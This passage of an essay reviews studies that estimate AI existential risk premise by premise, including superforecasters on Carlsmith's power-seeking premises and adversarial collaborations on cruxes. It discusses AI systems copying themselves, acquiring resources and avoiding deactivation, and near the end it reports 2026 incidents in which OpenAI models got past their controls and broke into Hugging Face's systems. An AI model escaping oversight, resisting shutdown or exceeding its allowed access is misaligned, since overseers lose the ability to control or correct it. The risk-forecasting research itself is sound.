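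BARD had a larger effect in the main experiment, where teams used it, than in the earlier one, where individuals did. This was mainly because the people without BARD did much worse, earning 17% of the points compared with 32% in the earlier experiment. The teams with BARD scored lower than the earlier individuals with BARD, who earned 48%. The earlier participants worked in a laboratory and could win bonuses for good answers, which may explain part of the difference in scores. The BARD researchers take the larger effect as a sign that teamwork added to the benefit. That is possible, but comparing BARD teams with teams using ordinary software would have given a clearer answer, and the researchers lacked the resources for it.

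BARD's software could also write simple explanations of a network. Language models can now help with much more of the work, from choosing variables to drafting the report. These experiments don't show whether this help would improve people's conclusions or make mistakes in a network harder to notice.

### Combining credences and forming them

BARD's problems gave participants all the probabilities they needed, so each question had an agreed correct answer. Participants still had to work out which variables affected which, but they didn't have to estimate the probabilities they started from. The experiments therefore tested whether people can combine credences correctly, without testing whether they can form good ones.

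The 50 analysts in the ACH trial had all the probabilities too, so BARD's better results can't be due only to an easier kind of task. ACH users had to turn exact percentages into a few coarse ratings and then discard the ratings that favoured a hypothesis. BARD's users could enter the percentages directly and let the software do the calculation. Using Bayes' theorem may not be enough by itself, because *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* also tested a method based on the theorem and found that it improved neither accuracy nor the handling of correlated evidence. None of these experiments compared ACH with BARD directly.

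For AI risk, BARD's results are most relevant to someone who already has credences and wants to know what follows from them. The results are encouraging for small networks, such as one that links a few premises to a common cause. Researchers have built much larger networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks, with numbers that experts had to supply, and the results are less encouraging for those.

The BARD experiments don't help to decide whether Carlsmith's third premise deserves his 40% or Soares's 90%. Karvetski and Mandel's graffiti cases are slightly more relevant, because participants had to assign their own numbers to vague evidence. But the researchers measured only whether participants' answers were consistent with those numbers, so someone whose numbers were all far too low could have got a perfect score.

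The BARD team listed this as the first gap to fill. They wanted new problems where participants estimate the probabilities themselves, but simple enough that markers can still judge the answers.

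## What happened when forecasters and experts worked through AI risk premise by premise

Participants in studies of AI risk give their own probability estimates, but nobody can check how accurate these are yet. The studies can still show where people disagree and whether going through the premises brings their views closer together.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and assign probabilities to its premises. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith at the time, paid for the project.

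| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Running product of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable. | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking systems cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 25% | 10% |
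| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone. | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If those premises hold, their medians imply a 0.5% chance of the rest of the chain, from the first serious harm to existential catastrophe, while his credences imply 25%. Their overall estimate was lower than his because they mostly expected the damage to stay limited, not because they doubted that powerful AI was coming or that it would be hard to make safe.

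Premise 5 matters most, because replacing their 5% with Carlsmith's 40% would multiply the product by eight, to 1.7%. A critic who suspects too little updating should also look at this premise first, because it is linked to premise 4.

The gap on premise 6 may mostly reflect different values rather than different forecasts, since whether the permanent disempowerment of humanity is an existential catastrophe depends partly on what one values. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that question.

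The medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%. These figures can be consistent, because the product of a group's medians need not match the group's median answer, or the view of anyone in it. Suppose Ana gives two premises 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cleo gives them 10% each. Their own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median answer is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. If Cleo gave both premises 90% instead, the median answer would still be 9%, but the product of the medians would be 81%.

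The survey also asked about the multiple-stage fallacy. Each superforecaster had to say whether multiplying their six credences gave a noticeably different number from estimating the same outcome directly, and in which direction. This is a good test because both numbers come from the same person. The group's median overall estimate, 1%, is five times the product of its median credences, as critics of multiplication would predict. But the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo shows that medians can produce such a gap without anyone making a mistake, so comparing medians can't replace the test. The median credences range from 5% to 90%, so the low product doesn't come from a habit of giving every premise about 50%.

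On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. This is consistent with the 1%, because they gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance and the later deadline allows another 130 years for a catastrophe. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by 2200, before adding any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% for APS systems. The definitions differ, so both can be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap.

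If the first two premises are taken as true, the product of the superforecasters' medians rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because they already expected both to be true. Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5% to 10%, so the arrival of powerful AI agents would widen the gap between the two estimates.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people giving lower numbers than he does.

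### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

Carlsmith chose his own premises, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked people which future events would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would raise or lower their estimate. The researchers used these answers to write 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions. A *conditional tree* is a simple Bayesian network that links such events to the final outcome.

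To rank the questions, the researchers used the *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their credence. Let p be the person's present credence in the catastrophe and q the credence after hearing the answer. The size of the change is

D(q) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the value of information is

P(yes) × D(q if yes) + P(no) × D(q if no).

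A question has a high value of information only if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecaster's estimate of the risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The question's value of information is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so this question would resolve about 2% of Alice's uncertainty.

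#### The ninefold gain

Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75, and the researchers used these quick answers to choose most of the 13 for the main comparison. The forecasters were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each of those 13. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

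Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, the interview questions were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones.

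The averages depend heavily on a few extreme answers. One of the best questions asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. It resolved 3.6% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, but 25% for one forecaster and an average of only about 0.5% for the other seven. That one forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their original estimate came from this scenario (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005).

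The comparison also favored the interview questions from the start. People on forecasting websites answer whatever questions interest them, such as whether an AI will pass a version of the Turing test, and nobody had picked those questions for what they reveal about extinction. Most of the interview questions, by contrast, had passed a screening by the same eight people who later rated them. But the screening was unreliable. The question that scored highest, about AI unintentionally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, had failed the screening, and the researchers added it back later. Even that question resolved only 6.3% of the uncertainty on average.

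McCaslin and colleagues also put some of the questions to 11 experts who were more worried about AI, with an average estimate of about 17%. One question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. A yes would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters slightly less. The superforecasters may have assumed that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all. Two people could therefore give this event the same probability but draw opposite conclusions about the risk if it happened, which is easy to miss unless someone also asks for their conditional estimates.

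Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of four events to show how the events depended on one another. They said they would be about 11 times as worried about extinction as before if all four happened, and about a third as worried if none did. By then their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. Those two may have changed their minds because they thought through the combinations, because of news about AI between July 2023 and early 2024, or both.

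Anyone can now try part of the exercise through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) by forecasting extinction from AI, four of the most informative indicators, and the chance of extinction given each indicator.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an earlier tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the participants had barely engaged with each other or hadn't understood the arguments.

 

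The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Of the 22 participants, 11 were worried about AI and 11 were sceptical, including nine superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, met opponents in moderated video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change what they believed. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which covered extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

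The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. Both groups listed the sceptics' argument that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The worried group also argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' summaries left this out. Soares raised the same objection to Carlsmith, and it matters for how to split the question into premises. But Rosenberg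 and colleagues quote only one worried participant making this argument, so the sceptics may not have heard it often.

#### How much the best cruxes explained

The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The worried group's median probability for this was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%.

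One pair of participants shows how little the answer would help. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. After a yes, Blake would still be at about 0.2%, but Yael would go up to 30.5%, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. After a no, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake gave a yes 15% and Yael 31.5%, and the researchers used a compromise of about 22%. The expected gap is then

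0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly lower figure, 21.5, which makes the reduction about 5%.

Even this one-point reduction occurs only because the compromise puts the chance of a yes below Yael's own estimate. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, the two possible results average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides also disagree about how likely a yes is.

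Most of the disagreement therefore remained unexplained by anything the participants expected to learn by 2030. Several cruxes together might explain more than 5% of it, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much any question could explain, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%.

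Apart from the METR question, the groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared about progress on alignment, and the sceptics about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction would reach 5%, and the worried group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve theirs. These answers are reasonable, since respected colleagues would presumably have a reason for changing their minds, but they don't specify what that reason would be.

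#### Agreement about the longer term

The two groups agreed about more than you would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the worried group thought there was an 88% chance. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the typical worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this by 2450.

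So the dispute is mainly about how likely disaster is once AI is very capable, and how soon it would follow. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith at much the same point in the argument. The two findings only weakly support each other, because most of the sceptics were also superforecasters and both groups gave their answers in spring 2023.

The project located the disagreement fairly well but did almost nothing to reduce it, which isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after finishing other projects of this kind. About 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Few gave up their original theory, though many understood the problem better afterward.

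The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. This difference could limit what any explicit argument achieves, because writing the steps down more clearly won't persuade someone who distrusts such arguments. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it would occur. Another reader accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

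### Which kinds of premise people dispute

Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement without recruiting participants. They had already used language models to extract arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, and about three quarters of those arguments rested on an unstated premise. The models then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and searched those for conflicting premises.

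The table gives the results for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements. Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder in each column.

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
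| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers talked most about present facts but disagreed about them only half as often as their share of the discussion would predict. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as the same measure would predict. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether helpful AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable.

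This helps in deciding what to do next, because research can test causal claims and forecasts can be checked against what happens, but neither would settle a clash of values. In the podcast's discussions of AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, because people disagreed about whether a relationship with an AI system can be real, though the sample for that topic was too small to be sure.

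People often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they say could miss conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models also recovered unstated premises. They add that the adversarial collaboration, which gave opponents weeks to state their values, also pointed to disagreements about causes and forecasts. This is a fair answer, but the superforecasters' 40% estimate for Carlsmith's sixth premise suggests that values explain some of the gap.

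Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, optimistic ones on 5.47 and neutral ones on 5.33. The differences are statistically significant but tiny, so pessimists don't rely on much longer arguments. The count also doesn't show how many of the premises have to be true. LeCun gives three separate arguments that catastrophic risks are manageable. Yampolskiy gives a single argument that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, and its premises support the conclusion in combination, so it is more vulnerable if one of them is false.

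Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. Deciding which premise two people really disagree about is harder than extracting what they said, especially when they never spoke to each other, because in a conversation one of them might have conceded the point or explained it differently.

### Whether any of this makes forecasts more accurate

Nobody can yet say whether working premise by premise makes estimates of AI risk more accurate. The final outcomes won't be known until 2070 or 2100, and most of the near-term questions don't resolve until 2030. The few early results on which forecasters did better are mixed.

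In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, though the experts' were closer. In the adversarial collaboration, however, the sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the worried group gave 10%. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems, which favours the sceptics' forecast. Neither group had expected to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from the answer.

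The METR question is harder to judge. OpenAI's models showed some of the abilities it describes when they got past their controls in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the question resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, and a single break-in doesn't establish all three. If an evaluator does conclude this, the sceptics' median should rise tenfold, to 1%, based on what they said in 2023. Asking them again would show whether people update as they say they will, which matters for every argument built on conditional credences.

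Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power. The worried group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. The incidents of 2026 come close to meeting this description, but stopping a system temporarily may not count as disabling it, and people could argue about whether the models were seeking power or just trying to finish a task.

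By 2030 it should be clearer which group forecast AI better in the short term. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in that group's estimates for 2100. The short-term results would also be weak evidence about whether explicit premises help, because both groups used the same procedure. To test the procedure, researchers could randomly assign forecasters to answer questions about the next year of AI development either directly or premise by premise, and then compare their scores.
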